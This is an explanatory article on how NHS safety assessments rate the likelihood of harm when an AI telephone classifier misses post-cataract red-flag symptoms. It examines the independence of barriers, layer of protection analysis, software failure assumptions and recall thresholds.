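# Layered safety barriers and the likelihood rating of AI misclassification

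## How a safety assessment arrives at a likelihood rating

In a safety assessment, a likelihood rating is a word or number on a fixed scale that indicates how probable a given harm is. When an AI system sorts people or cases, harm often starts when it classifies a dangerous case as harmless and nobody acts on it. Assessors often rate the likelihood of harm from such errors as "low" because there are several barriers, which are safeguards that can stop an error from causing harm. For example, software telephones some patients after cataract operations to ask about symptoms. The barriers may include a classifier tuned to miss few symptoms, a step in which patients confirm the software's interpretation of their answers, and a clinician who reviews the calls. A symptom would have to be missed at all three before the patient was harmed.

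English health care is useful for studying this reasoning because two national standards require people to write it down. DCB0129 covers the manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy and use them. (DCB stands for Data Coordination Board, which accepted the standards for publication.) A manufacturer assesses its product in general, and each hospital that installs the product then assesses it again for its own staff, patients and ways of working. Under both standards, a clinical safety officer, who is a senior registered clinician trained in risk management, leads the work. The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

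### One entry in a hazard log

Most of the detail behind a safety case is in the hazard log, a table that records each hazard, its causes, its barriers and its ratings. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, assessors find hazards by asking "what if" questions about each function of the product.

In one entry for the telephone software, the assessor might name the hazard as "patient with a red-flag symptom gets no referral". A red-flag symptom is one that should send the patient back for clinical review. Under causes, the assessor might write that the speech recogniser can mishear the patient, or that patients describe pain in words the classifier handles badly. The assessor then rates severity. An untreated infection could leave one patient with a permanent, life-changing disability, which is "major",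 the second-worst of five levels on the scale in NHS safety cases. Next, the assessor lists the barriers and picks a likelihood that takes them into account. A grid combines severity and likelihood into a score for the residual risk, the risk that remains once the assessor has counted the barriers. Someone must then decide whether the organisation can accept that score.

The safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which specifies the patient information that care services share, contains such a grid. The table shows the grid's five likelihood categories and the scores for the three worst levels of severity.

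| Likelihood | Meaning | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Certain or almost certain | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | Very possible; expected in most cases | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | Possible | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | "Could occur but in the great majority of occasions will not" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | Negligible or nearly so | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. An organisation may accept a 3 only when further risk reduction is impractical, and a 2 when the cost of further reduction outweighs the benefit. A 1, which occurs only at the two milder severities, requires no action.

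The effect of a "low" likelihood rating therefore depends on the severity column. In the example the severity is major, and "low" scores 3, the same as "medium", so the assessor still has to show that nothing more can practicably be done. For "considerable" harm, such as a severe injury from which one patient should soon recover, lowering the likelihood from medium to low changes the score from undesirable to tolerable. For catastrophic harm, "low" is not enough to make the risk acceptable. The scale counts permanent disability in a single patient as major and in several patients as catastrophic. Because one classifier serves every caller, a blind spot can hurt more than one of them, so the choice between "single" and "multiple" may matter more than the choice of likelihood.

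None of the five definitions sets a numerical threshold, though some other risk matrices attach numerical bands to their categories. The safety case report for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which concerns the NHS's urgent-care telephone line, defines "low" in the same words. Neither DCB standard requires this scale. According to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*, each standard's specification defines the requirements and leaves users to decide how to meet them, while separate implementation guidance suggests approaches.

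### From a classifier's errors to the probability of harm

An assessor who wants something firmer than a verbal judgement will probably turn to the classifier's test results. These come from a confusion table, which sets what the classifier did against what was true. Suppose that it handles 1,000 calls and that 50 of the callers have a red-flag symptom (all the figures in this example are invented):

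| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag symptom | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No red-flag symptom | 105 | 845 | 950 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The 5 dangerous cases that the classifier lets through are misses, or false negatives. The 105 harmless cases that it flags are false alarms. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, here 45 out of 150, or 30%. An "error rate" combines the two kinds of mistake and can mislead badly. This classifier gets 110 cases wrong, or 11%. A program that never flagged anyone would miss every patient who needed help, but it would get only 50 cases wrong, or 5%.

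None of these figures is the probability of harm. ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, treats risk as a combination of the severity of a harm and the probability that it occurs, and an annex splits that probability in two. The first part, P1, is the probability that a hazardous situation arises. The second, P2, is the probability that the hazardous situation then leads to harm. The probability of harm is the product of the two:

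P(harm) = P1 × P2

In the telephone example, the hazardous situation is a patient at home with a red-flag symptom and no referral. If the classifier were the only barrier, P1 per call would be the share of calls in which the patient has such a symptom (0.05) times the share of those that the classifier misses (0.10), which is 0.005, or 5 calls in 1,000. The classifier's miss rate of 10% is twenty times as large because it counts only patients who have the symptom. If the hospital began to call a sicker group and the share of patients with such a symptom doubled, P1 would double even though the classifier had not changed. Further barriers between the classifier and the missed referral would lower P1.

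P2 depends on factors that tests of the classifier don't measure. Some patients will call the hospital anyway when their pain gets worse, and some complaints will clear up without treatment. A leaflet that tells patients when to call for help lowers P2 but doesn't change P1. If one missed patient in five came to harm, the probability of harm would be 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one call in 1,000.

A rate of one harm per 1,000 calls can still be rated "low" or "very high", depending on the unit. Counted per call, it fits the definition of "low", because no harm follows in 999 calls out of 1,000. But a service that makes 20,000 calls a year would be expected to harm about 20 patients, so counted per year, harm is "certain or almost certain", the definition of "very high". The NHS definitions use the word "occasions" without specifying whether an occasion is a call, a patient or a year of operation.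 The log entry therefore needs to state the unit, or two careful assessors could rate the same data at opposite ends of the scale.

ISO 14971 and the DCB standards overlap, but a manufacturer whose product falls under both has to satisfy both. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, a guide for health and care organisations, notes that the DCB standards cover only risks to patients, while ISO 14971 also covers risks to users. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer may keep its risk file private and disclose only the residual risks. A hospital can, however, demand the DCB0129 safety case report, which may show which barriers the manufacturer relied on.

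### Ratings before and after barriers

A hazard log normally rates each hazard twice, once for initial risk and once for residual risk. NHS Digital and PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), written for a standard on children's health records, does this for seven hazards. The assessors concluded from the initial ratings that the hazards needed additional barriers. They then judged the residual risk tolerable, provided that those barriers and the other measures in the log were successfully implemented. The residual rating is therefore partly a forecast, because it describes the risk once the barriers are in place and working.

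The difference between the initial likelihood rating and the rating after barriers shows what the barriers contribute only if the assessor counts each barrier once. Suppose nurses already review some of the calls, and the assessor takes this into account by rating the initial likelihood "medium" instead of "high". If the assessor then lists the same review as a barrier and lowers the rating to "low", one review has lowered the rating by two steps.

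Assessors are more likely to count a safeguard twice with an AI classifier than with most other components, because the classifier is both the source of the error and a barrier against it. For example, an assessor may take the initial likelihood from the miss rate of the finished classifier, which already reflects its tuning for high recall, and then list that tuning as a barrier that lowers the likelihood further.

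The official wording does little to prevent this. Safehand, a consultancy that teaches more than 25 courses a year on the standards, traced the confusion to two terms in NHS England's hazard log template, "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" (the template calls barriers "controls"). The standard does not define existing controls, but the implementation guidance describes them as measures already in place that will stay in place, and counts them towards the initial rating. Safehand points out that a new barrier therefore lowers the residual risk while it is still planned, but should lower the initial risk once it is installed, because it is then "existing". As a result, organisations fill in the columns very differently. Safehand bases the initial rating only on the clinical setting and the product's intended use, including professional training and common practice, and counts everything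 else towards the residual rating. Other conventions would also work, as long as the organisation records in the log which barriers it counted towards the initial rating and does not count them again towards the residual rating.

### The standards under review

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England launched a review in December 2024 and gave AI as one of its reasons, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). Eleven focus groups followed between January and July 2025, and all of them named AI governance as a gap. A public consultation, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It cited AI that supports clinical decisions, as well as voice recognition and machine learning, which are becoming routine in patient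 care. The supporting information for the *National review* says that such technologies bring "novel risk profiles" which the present standards do not adequately address.

The *National review* questionnaire has 41 questions, including one on whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. No question is specifically about the likelihood scale, although respondents could raise it under a general question on terms that need clarifying. NHS England has promised a report on the responses with a proposed approach to revision, but does not appear to have published it yet. The directory entry for DCB0129, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), still listed the standard as active on 20 September 2026.

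The legal force of the standards may also change. NHS pages often call them mandatory, but the supporting information states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the present versions, which is a weaker duty than compliance. Amendments to the underlying Act that came into force in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a duty to comply, which can extend to IT providers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use those powers.

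Many NHS technologies have no documented assessment. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025). They counted 14,747 deployments, so a product in use at ten hospitals counts ten times. Where organisations supplied the relevant data, 17.3% of deployments (1,612 of 9,292) had assurance under both standards, and 70.1% (5,982 of 8,536) had no documented assurance under either. The two percentages come from different subsets of deployments, and the organisations reported on themselves, some with narrow ideas of what counts as health IT. Two of the four authors earn money from clinical safety services. These limitations seem unlikely to overturn such a lopsided result, though a missing document does not prove that a system is unsafe.

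A follow-up by the same team looked at who carries out the assessments. BMJ Group's August 2026 press release, *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, reports an average of about one full-time clinical safety officer per organisation. Respondents' comments suggested that even this overstates the time available, since most officers have other duties. In their earlier paper, Oskrochi and colleagues reported that officers typically receive 9 to 12 hours of training before they qualify. They did not grade the existing safety cases, but they mention templates with minimal changes and complete safety cases that one organisation took from another without adapting them. A "low" likelihood rating copied this way can depend on a review step that the second organisation does not have.

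## Multiplying barriers: the arithmetic and the rules for giving credit

The NHS grid has no rule for turning a list of barriers into a single likelihood rating. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates generally gives the right answer only if the barriers fail independently of each other. The informal argument that three barriers together must stop nearly all errors, because each stops most of them, relies on the same multiplication and so also depends on independence.

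### The product and the upper bound

Suppose the telephone software makes 10,000 calls and 1,000 of the patients have a red-flag symptom. The classifier has a recall of 90%, so it misses 10% of these patients. The software then tells patients what it understood, and they fail to correct 20% of its errors. Finally, a clinician reviews the calls and overlooks 10% of the patients who need a referral. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe a real service.

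The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that get past all three barriers. To calculate it, one follows the patients through the barriers in order:

joint miss rate = P(classifier misses) × P(confirmation fails, given that the classifier missed) × P(review fails, given that the classifier missed and confirmation failed)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it always holds. If 100 of the 1,000 patients get past the classifier, 20 of those 100 get past confirmation, and 2 of those 20 get past review, then 2 of the 1,000 get past all three.

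These conditional probabilities are hard to obtain. The last factor, for example, is the reviewers' failure rate on the patients whom both earlier barriers have missed, and a hospital will seldom have that figure. It is more likely to have a single failure probability for each barrier, which is how often the barrier would fail if it faced every dangerous case. For the review step, clinicians could check all 1,000 calls, and by assumption they would overlook 100 patients. For the confirmation step, a tester could make the software state a wrong interpretation to all 1,000 patients and count the 200 who accept it.

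The barriers are independent if these single probabilities stay the same whatever the other barriers did. In the example, the patients whom the classifier misses would have to be no worse than anyone else at correcting the software, and no harder for a clinician to spot. Only then can the assessor put the single probabilities into the chain:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002

That leaves 2 missed patients out of 1,000. The 20% needs no assumption if the hospital counted corrections only in calls where the classifier had missed a symptom, because it is then already the conditional probability that the chain rule requires. The 10% for review would still need the assumption, unless someone had measured it on calls that had got past both earlier barriers.

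Without independence, the single probabilities yield only an upper bound. Anyone who gets past all three barriers has got past each of them, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest single failure probability:

joint miss rate ≤ min(0.10, 0.20, 0.10) = 0.10

The bound therefore allows 100 missed patients, which is the result if all three barriers fail for the same 100 people. This could happen if those patients play down their symptoms. For example, a patient says that the eye is "a bit gritty, nothing to complain about", and the classifier records no pain. The software asks the patient to confirm that there is no pain, and the patient politely agrees. A clinician then skims the transcript, in which the patient has now twice denied having a problem, and doesn't catch the error.

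| After this barrier | Assumed failure probability | Patients still missed if the barriers are independent | Patients still missed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Classifier | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Confirmation | 20% | 20 | 100 |
| Review | 10% | 2 | 100 |

In the worst case, the second and third barriers catch none of the patients that the first one misses. The true number could also be lower than 2 if clinicians were especially good at the cases that the classifier tends to get wrong. The three individual probabilities are compatible with anything from 0 to 100 missed patients, and only evidence about how the barriers fail together can narrow that range.

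The NHS likelihood scale does not separate these outcomes: counted per call, both 2 and 100 missed patients in 10,000 calls would be "low".

An assessor who multiplies miss rates without checking for independence can also reach almost any rating by adding weak barriers to the log. For example, ten barriers that each fail half the time would have a joint miss rate below one in 1,000 if they were independent, but it could be as high as 50% if they were not.

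### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers in process safety, the discipline that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, have rules about which barriers may enter the multiplication. Their method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out in a 2001 book. LOPA deals with one scenario at a time. Take a petrol tank that overflows, after which the vapour ignites and kills someone. (The figures in this example are invented.)

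The analyst first estimates the frequency of the initiating event, the event that starts the scenario. If a site fills the tank 100 times a year and the operator misjudges the free space once in 100 fills, the frequency is 1 a year.

The analyst then lists the independent protection layers, which are the barriers that pass certain tests. The analyst gives each one a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. Suppose the only such barrier is a high-level alarm with an operator who responds to it, and it fails on 20% of demands. The tank then overflows 0.2 times a year.

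An overflow harms someone only if the vapour ignites while a person is in range. LOPA calls such circumstances conditional modifiers, and they do roughly the same work as P2 in ISO 14971. If their combined probability is 0.05, the estimate is:

1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 deaths a year

The analyst compares this estimate with a target frequency, the highest that the company will tolerate. If the target is 0.0001 a year, the estimate is 100 times too high, so the site needs another barrier that fails on no more than one demand in 100. If several initiating events can lead to the same overflow, the analyst calculates a frequency for each and adds them up.

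So LOPA relies on the product, but counts only barriers that meet strict conditions. Chambers (2016), then a LOPA specialist at the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives three in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. A barrier must be independent of the initiating event, the conditional modifiers and every other barrier. It must be effective, meaning it can prevent the unsafe state without help from any other measure. And it must be auditable, so that the company can demonstrate the first two properties with documents.

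Chambers summarises effectiveness as "detect – think – do". An alarm that nobody acts on only detects. Companies often claim credit for an operator who would notice a problem, but don't show that the operator could act on it in time.

Independence is hardest to show when the barrier is a person. According to Chambers, HSE refuses credit for an operator who must use another barrier's valve, who relies on the sensor and display of the ordinary control system, or who has other demands on their time. The last condition alone would exclude many human checks.

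Even when a barrier passes the tests, its owner cannot claim whatever figure they calculate for it. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, caps the credit for the "basic process control system", which covers everything a site uses for normal running, including the actions of operators. To claim more, a company needs a separate safety system designed, tested and maintained under the standard, which grades such systems by safety integrity level (SIL).

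| What the analyst claims | Most favourable figure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control system as the initiating event | 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.1 a year |
| Ordinary control system as a barrier | 0.1 per demand |
| Alarm plus operator, if each fails on 10% of demands | 0.19 per demand |
| Safety system at SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 per demand |
| Safety system at SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 per demand |

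The figure of 0.19 arises because the barrier needs both the alarm and the operator to work. Both work in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so the barrier fails in the other 19%. Splitting one barrier into its necessary parts therefore raises its estimated failure probability. Separate barriers must all fail before harm follows, so an analyst who mistakes the two parts for two barriers would multiply 0.1 by 0.1 and claim a failure probability of 0.01, which is 19 times too low.

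For equipment, engineers can calculate the probability of failure on demand. If a device develops hidden faults at a rate of λ a year and technicians test it every T years, a fault stays undiscovered for half an interval on average, so the probability is about λ × T / 2. A sensor with a fault rate of 0.1 a year and an annual test would fail on about 5% of demands. For people, analysts use a human error probability instead, which is the chance of a mistake each time someone does the task. Chambers treats the two as only roughly equivalent and says it is difficult to establish whether operators stay as reliable as estimated.

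### Fifteen studies after Buncefield

LOPA's rules are simple to state, but even companies with a strong reason to apply them carefully got them wrong. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, and the vapour cloud exploded. The official investigation board recommended that fuel sites install highly reliable overfill prevention and that the industry agree on a method for deciding how reliable it must be. A joint group of industry and regulators proposed LOPA as that method. UKOPA (2008), an association of pipeline operators, noted that sites had to complete their assessments by June 2007 and that the authorities then found fundamental errors in a sample of them.

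HSE gave 15 of the LOPA studies to its laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven in detail and tabulated data from all 15. Many of the studies failed to show that their barriers were independent. Two barriers often shared a level sensor or a programmable controller, the industrial computer that processes the signals. One company labelled two alarm systems as independent layers, although both appeared to run through a single controller whose failure would have disabled both.

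Operators were another shared component. In 11 of the 15 studies, both barriers relied on a person responding to an alarm, and only four sites had a second barrier that closed the valve automatically. The people who did the filling often had to answer the alarms too, so a worker who had misunderstood which tank was filling might also misunderstand the alarm.

Shared equipment has also caused real releases. SAFTENG's *Overfill prevention system was not independent of the Basic Process Control System* describes an HSE investigation of a petrol overfill in a vapour recovery unit. When the control system failed, the overfill protection failed with it, and petrol escaped.

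Some studies arrived at implausible numbers before they counted any barriers. One company considered a ship that arrives with more ethanol than its papers state. It multiplied 14 deliveries a year by 0.001 for the excess, 0.001 for the third party who fails to notice it, and 0.1 for the operator who monitors the transfer. The result is 0.0000014 a year, or once in about 700,000 years. Chambers and colleagues doubted that such steps could be treated as independent and suspected that the company had counted the monitoring operator again as a barrier.

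The human error figures in that calculation came from a table in IEC 61511, which gives only suggested ranges. The most common problem in the review was that studies used figures from the standard without enough justification, and all 15 did so. The same company gave an operator's check of the free space in a tank a failure probability of 0.001. Another company analysed its operators' calculation of free space under the conditions at its own site and arrived at 0.048, nearly fifty times as high. The reviewers considered that analysis reasonable, although they thought the second company might have been too cautious about human error overall.

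The second company's study had other problems. It took some error probabilities from an official worked example whose numbers were invented to demonstrate the method. It also claimed credit for two vapour and liquid detectors the site had not installed. The study put the chance of failing to notice an overflow at 0.019 with the detectors. Without them, only an operator's patrol remained, and the chance was 0.75. When the reviewers substituted values they found more realistic, the estimated accident frequency rose from about 0.0004 to 0.008 a year. The site's missing barrier could then fail on no more than one demand in 8,000, compared with about one in 380 under the company's own figures.

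Some studies double-counted low staffing, using it first as a reason nobody would be near the tank and then as a reason an explosion would be unlikely to kill anyone. One study double-counted the tank gauge by treating its failure as the initiating event and then claiming credit for its alarm. Fourteen of the 15 studies lacked a sensitivity analysis, which would have shown how far their conclusions depended on doubtful inputs.

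These errors did not always lead to bad decisions. Eleven of the studies recommended a new or better safety system anyway, which the reviewers thought sensible given the quality of the numbers. The reviewers worked from documents without visiting the sites, and warned that some of their comments might be wrong. Fifteen studies from one industry also cannot establish how common such mistakes are elsewhere. But these companies were writing for a regulator after a major explosion, usually with help from consultants, so hospitals with less time and training are unlikely to do much better.

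British fuel sites responded partly by relying less on people. According to Chambers, tank filling before Buncefield depended on operators both to run the process and to catch its errors, and afterwards sites added an electromechanical barrier as a last resort. The industry's later guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, has an appendix on applying LOPA to tank overflow. For human checks, it defines a formal "operator crosscheck" that must be independent of the control system, lead to an appropriate action and leave auditable records.

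### Putting the three AI barriers through the tests

No law or standard requires a hospital to apply LOPA to telephone calls, and LOPA's ceilings are based on experience with valves and alarms. The three tests are easier to apply to calls because they concern the logic of multiplication.

The classifier most easily passes the auditability test, because developers can run it on recorded calls and count its misses. Whether it is independent depends on how the assessor describes the scenario. If the initiating event is "the classifier misses a red-flag symptom", the classifier cannot also be a barrier, just as a tank gauge cannot protect against its own failure. If the initiating event is "a patient with a red-flag symptom answers the phone", the classifier may count as a barrier with a failure probability of 0.10. Either way, 100 patients depend on the remaining barriers. Combining the two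 descriptions in the log would count the classifier twice. The classifier is also effective only if its flags lead to action, such as a booking that a member of staff will see.

A recall of 90% means a failure probability of 0.1, which happens to be the lowest that an analyst following IEC 61511 can claim for an ordinary control system. If the developers improved recall to 99%, the measured failure probability would fall to 0.01, but the analyst could still claim only 0.1. Chambers and colleagues state explicitly that a detailed calculation does not change this limit. The limit seems harsh for a classifier with extensive test results, and a hospital might reasonably depart from it. But the reason for it still applies: a good test result does not establish that the developers will control changes to the software, or that someone will notice when its performance declines.

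The confirmation step is harder to treat as independent. It uses the same telephone line and speech recogniser as the classifier, and it relies on the patient who described the symptom unclearly to correct the misunderstanding. Patients know what they meant and can supply information that the software lacks, which is an argument for giving the step credit. But they can object only to what the software tells them, and their objection has to pass through the recogniser that may have caused the error. Their position closely resembles that of an operator who depends on the control system's own sensor and display, for whom HSE would refuse credit. The step may still prevent many errors, but an assessor who follows the rule leaves it out of the multiplication until someone has measured how often it catches the classifier's actual misses.

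Whether human review passes depends on how the hospital organises it. A clinician who listens to whole recordings in time set aside for it can reasonably be counted as independent. A clinician who reads the software's summary between other duties relies on the output that the review should be checking. Like the alarm and its operator, review also needs every step of "detect – think – do" to work: the call has to reach a clinician, the clinician has to notice the symptom, and someone has to contact the patient. If 10% of the calls never arrived and clinicians overlooked 10% of the symptoms in the rest, review would fail for 19% of the patients. The hospital can make the step auditable by recording who reviewed which call and what they decided, but it would have to measure how often reviewers notice a miss.

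These judgements change the result of the running calculation. With credit for the classifier and for a well-organised review, but none for confirmation, the estimate becomes:

1,000 × 0.10 × 1 × 0.10 = 10 missed patients

If review also fails the tests, the estimate is 100, equal to the upper bound. An assessor can get down to 2 only by giving full credit to a barrier that shares most of its parts with the first.

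### Assuming that software will fail

A more drastic way to handle a doubtful probability, found in medical device standards, is to set it to 1. The idea comes from IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software. Under the 2006 edition, if a hazard could result from software not behaving as specified, the manufacturer had to assume that the malfunction would occur. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, the standard's justification was that there was no agreed statistical method for estimating how often software fails.

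Under a 2015 amendment, manufacturers assume a probability of 1 only when they assign the software to a safety class, which determines how rigorously they must develop and document it. A member of the joint working group, quoted by the Johner Institute, maintains that the original rule was never meant for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Many people in the field nevertheless read it that way, and according to the institute some auditors still do.

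Under the amendment text published by SIST (2015), the Slovenian standards body, the class depends on the risk that remains after the manufacturer has counted measures outside the software, such as hardware, an independent software system or health care procedures. Software belongs in class A if the remaining risk is acceptable. If that risk is unacceptable, the software belongs in class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury, and in class C when it is serious injury or death. For the telephone software, a clinician's review could count as an external measure. The confirmation step could not, because it runs inside the software, and this matches its result under the LOPA tests.

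One argument for extending the assumption to the classifier's line in a hazard log is that software tends to fail on the same kinds of input every time, whereas a sensor breaks at some moment and then fails on whichever demands come next. A classifier that cannot handle the word "gritty" may miss nearly every patient who uses it. For those patients the probability of a miss is close to 1, and the 10% is only an average over the mix of callers in the test. If the hospital starts to call a different group, that average may no longer apply. Assuming a probability of 1 also directs the assessor's attention to the barriers outside the software, which have to be good enough without it.

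One argument against the assumption is that the 2006 rule concerned software that departs from its specification. A classifier with a specified recall of 90% that misses one patient in ten is performing as specified. Its developers can count such misses, so the original reason for the rule, the lack of a method for estimating how often software fails, largely no longer applies. The assumption also gives classifiers with 60% and 99% recall the same likelihood of failure in the hazard log, which makes the log of little use to a hospital choosing between them.

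The Johner Institute also raises general objections to assuming that software has a failure probability of 100%. A single correct output in testing refutes that figure. The probability of user error is also hard to estimate, yet nobody assumes that users always make mistakes. And a rough estimate is often enough, since a category in a risk matrix usually spans a factor of about 100.

The institute's own substitute is less convincing for a classifier. The institute suggests that manufacturers can assume a failure probability of at most 0.01 per use case if they develop software properly and their tests cover nearly all of the relevant code, but it gives no derivation for this figure. A typical neural network also runs much the same code whether its answer is right or wrong, so a test can execute every line and reveal almost nothing about which symptoms the classifier will miss.

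If the classifier always fails and the other two barriers are independent, the running calculation gives 1,000 × 1 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 20 missed patients. That is ten times the original result but a fifth of the upper bound. An assessor who gives the classifier no credit but still multiplies the other two barriers is therefore less cautious than one who accepts its 90% recall but doubts that the barriers are independent.

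The most defensible approach is probably to treat misses and defects separately. For ordinary misses, the log can use the measured rate, as long as the test calls resemble the real ones. For defects, it makes sense to assume that the defect happens and see which barriers remain, because tests of the previous version can't show how likely a new defect is. Suppose that an update cuts off the last two seconds of every answer. The confirmation step would probably fail too, because the patient's "no, that's wrong" passes through the same damaged recogniser. That would leave only the clinician's review. If the clinicians had full recordings and still overlooked 10% of the 1,000 patients, 100 would go without a referral.

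## The first barrier: a classifier tuned for high recall

In the running calculation, the classifier had an assumed recall of 90%, so it missed 100 of 1,000 patients with a red-flag symptom. Developers can often raise recall without improving the classifier, by making it flag more calls. This also causes more false alarms, which take up clinicians' time. Before assessors use a recall figure in a hazard log, they need to know what the developers counted, how many examples they had, and who decided which patients really had a problem.

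### From score to decision

Most classifiers produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold above which the software flags the call. The table compares four thresholds for the same classifier on 10,000 calls, 1,000 of which involve a red-flag symptom. All the figures are invented.

| Threshold | Missed patients | Recall | False alarms | Calls sent to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
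| 0.50 | 200 | 80% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 90% | 600 | 1,500 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 98% | 2,520 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99% | 3,220 | 4,210 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 finds 80 more patients. It also sends clinicians 2,000 more calls, of which 1,920 are false alarms. If each call takes five minutes, the extra calls add about 167 hours of work, or roughly two hours per additional patient found.

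Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the scores are calibrated, which means that 2% of the calls with a score of 0.02 really involve a red-flag symptom, and so on for other scores. For a call with probability p, passing it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper whenever p is above this threshold:

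threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the hospital considers one miss as bad as 49 false alarms, the threshold is 1/50, or 0.02. The table supports this choice: lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 adds 24 false alarms for each additional infected patient caught, which is below 49, but lowering it further to 0.01 adds 70. A threshold of 0.50, a common default, would be right only if a missed infection were no worse than an unnecessary phone call.

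The formula fails if the scores are not calibrated, and neural networks' scores often aren't. In that case, developers can choose the threshold from a table of counts like the one above, as long as the counts come from calls they did not use for training. A false alarm also does more harm once clinicians run out of time. No practical threshold will catch the patients whom the classifier confidently scores as harmless. At a threshold of 0.01, the classifier still misses 10 patients among the 5,790 calls it doesn't flag.

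A telephone agent may have more than one threshold. Dora, made by the British company Ufonia, telephones patients after cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision, floaters (specks that drift across the field of view) and flashing lights. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dutch version. An intent classifier assigns each answer to one of a set of meanings, such as "red eye", and attaches a confidence score. If the score is too low, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase, up to twice. If the information about a symptom is still incomplete, Dora marks the whole call as a potential concern.

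That last rule is cautious, but asking again can cause misses. Two patients in the Dutch study reported floaters, but Dora failed to capture their answers. When it repeated the question, both patients said no, and it recorded that they had no floaters. Flagging every call with an unclear first answer would have caught both cases but also raised more false alarms.

### What a recall figure counts

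Developers can easily test an intent classifier on single utterances (one turn of the patient's speech). A hospital needs to know what share of patients with a problem will be detected over the whole call. Recall per symptom is an intermediate measure, and the same software can score differently on all three.

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024), the first large British study of Dora, compared Dora's decisions with those of ophthalmologists who listened to the calls. The reported percentages and intervals imply that the ophthalmologists identified 62 significant symptoms and that Dora recognised 55 of them (89%). Dora flagged 60 (94%) of the 64 patients whom the ophthalmologists wanted to review. The figure per patient can be higher because Dora needs to recognise only one symptom to flag a patient who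 has both pain and floaters.

Meinert and colleagues also report 7 false negatives in 948 symptom assessments, or 0.7%. That total includes 886 assessments in which the patient did not have the symptom, so Dora could not have missed it. Dora missed 7 of the 62 symptoms that were present, or 11%. An assessor who entered 0.7% in the hazard log as the classifier's miss rate would understate it by a factor of about 15.

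Recall per patient also depends on how many chances the patient gets to mention a symptom. If the software recognises each mention with probability r, independently of the others, and one recognised mention is enough, then after k mentions:

recall per patient = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If r = 70% and mentions are independent, recall is 70% after one mention, 91% after two and 97% after three. But mentions may not be independent, because people tend to repeat their own words. Suppose that 70% of patients use words that the classifier always recognises and 30% use words that it never does. Recall is then 70% per utterance and also 70% per patient, however often patients repeat themselves. Recall in a real service probably lies between these extremes, and developers can measure it only by testing whole calls. If the software lets a later answer replace an earlier one, as happened with the two Dutch patients,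 an extra question can lower recall.

An average over symptoms can hide one that the classifier handles badly. In this invented test, the classifier recognises 93% of all utterances that describe a symptom:

| Symptom | Test utterances | Recognised | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Redness | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| Floaters | 100 | 94 | 94% |
| Sudden loss of vision | 20 | 8 | 40% |
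| All | 500 | 463 | 93% |

Sudden loss of vision may be the most urgent symptom in the table, and the classifier misses 12 of 20 descriptions of it. Those 20 descriptions hardly affect the total because they make up only 4% of the test. Averaging the four recall figures with equal weight gives 81%, which at least shows a problem. A 2025 University of York thesis describes a telephone agent, given the pseudonym Hinata, that follows up cataract patients in NHS hospitals. For Hinata, the required figure was 90%. Such a requirement rules out this kind of weakness only if developers have to meet it for each symptom separately.

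### What 18 out of 20 can support

If the developers retrain the classifier and it then recognises 18 of the 20 descriptions of sudden vision loss, its measured recall for that symptom is 90%. With only 20 examples, that result could owe a lot to luck, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is.

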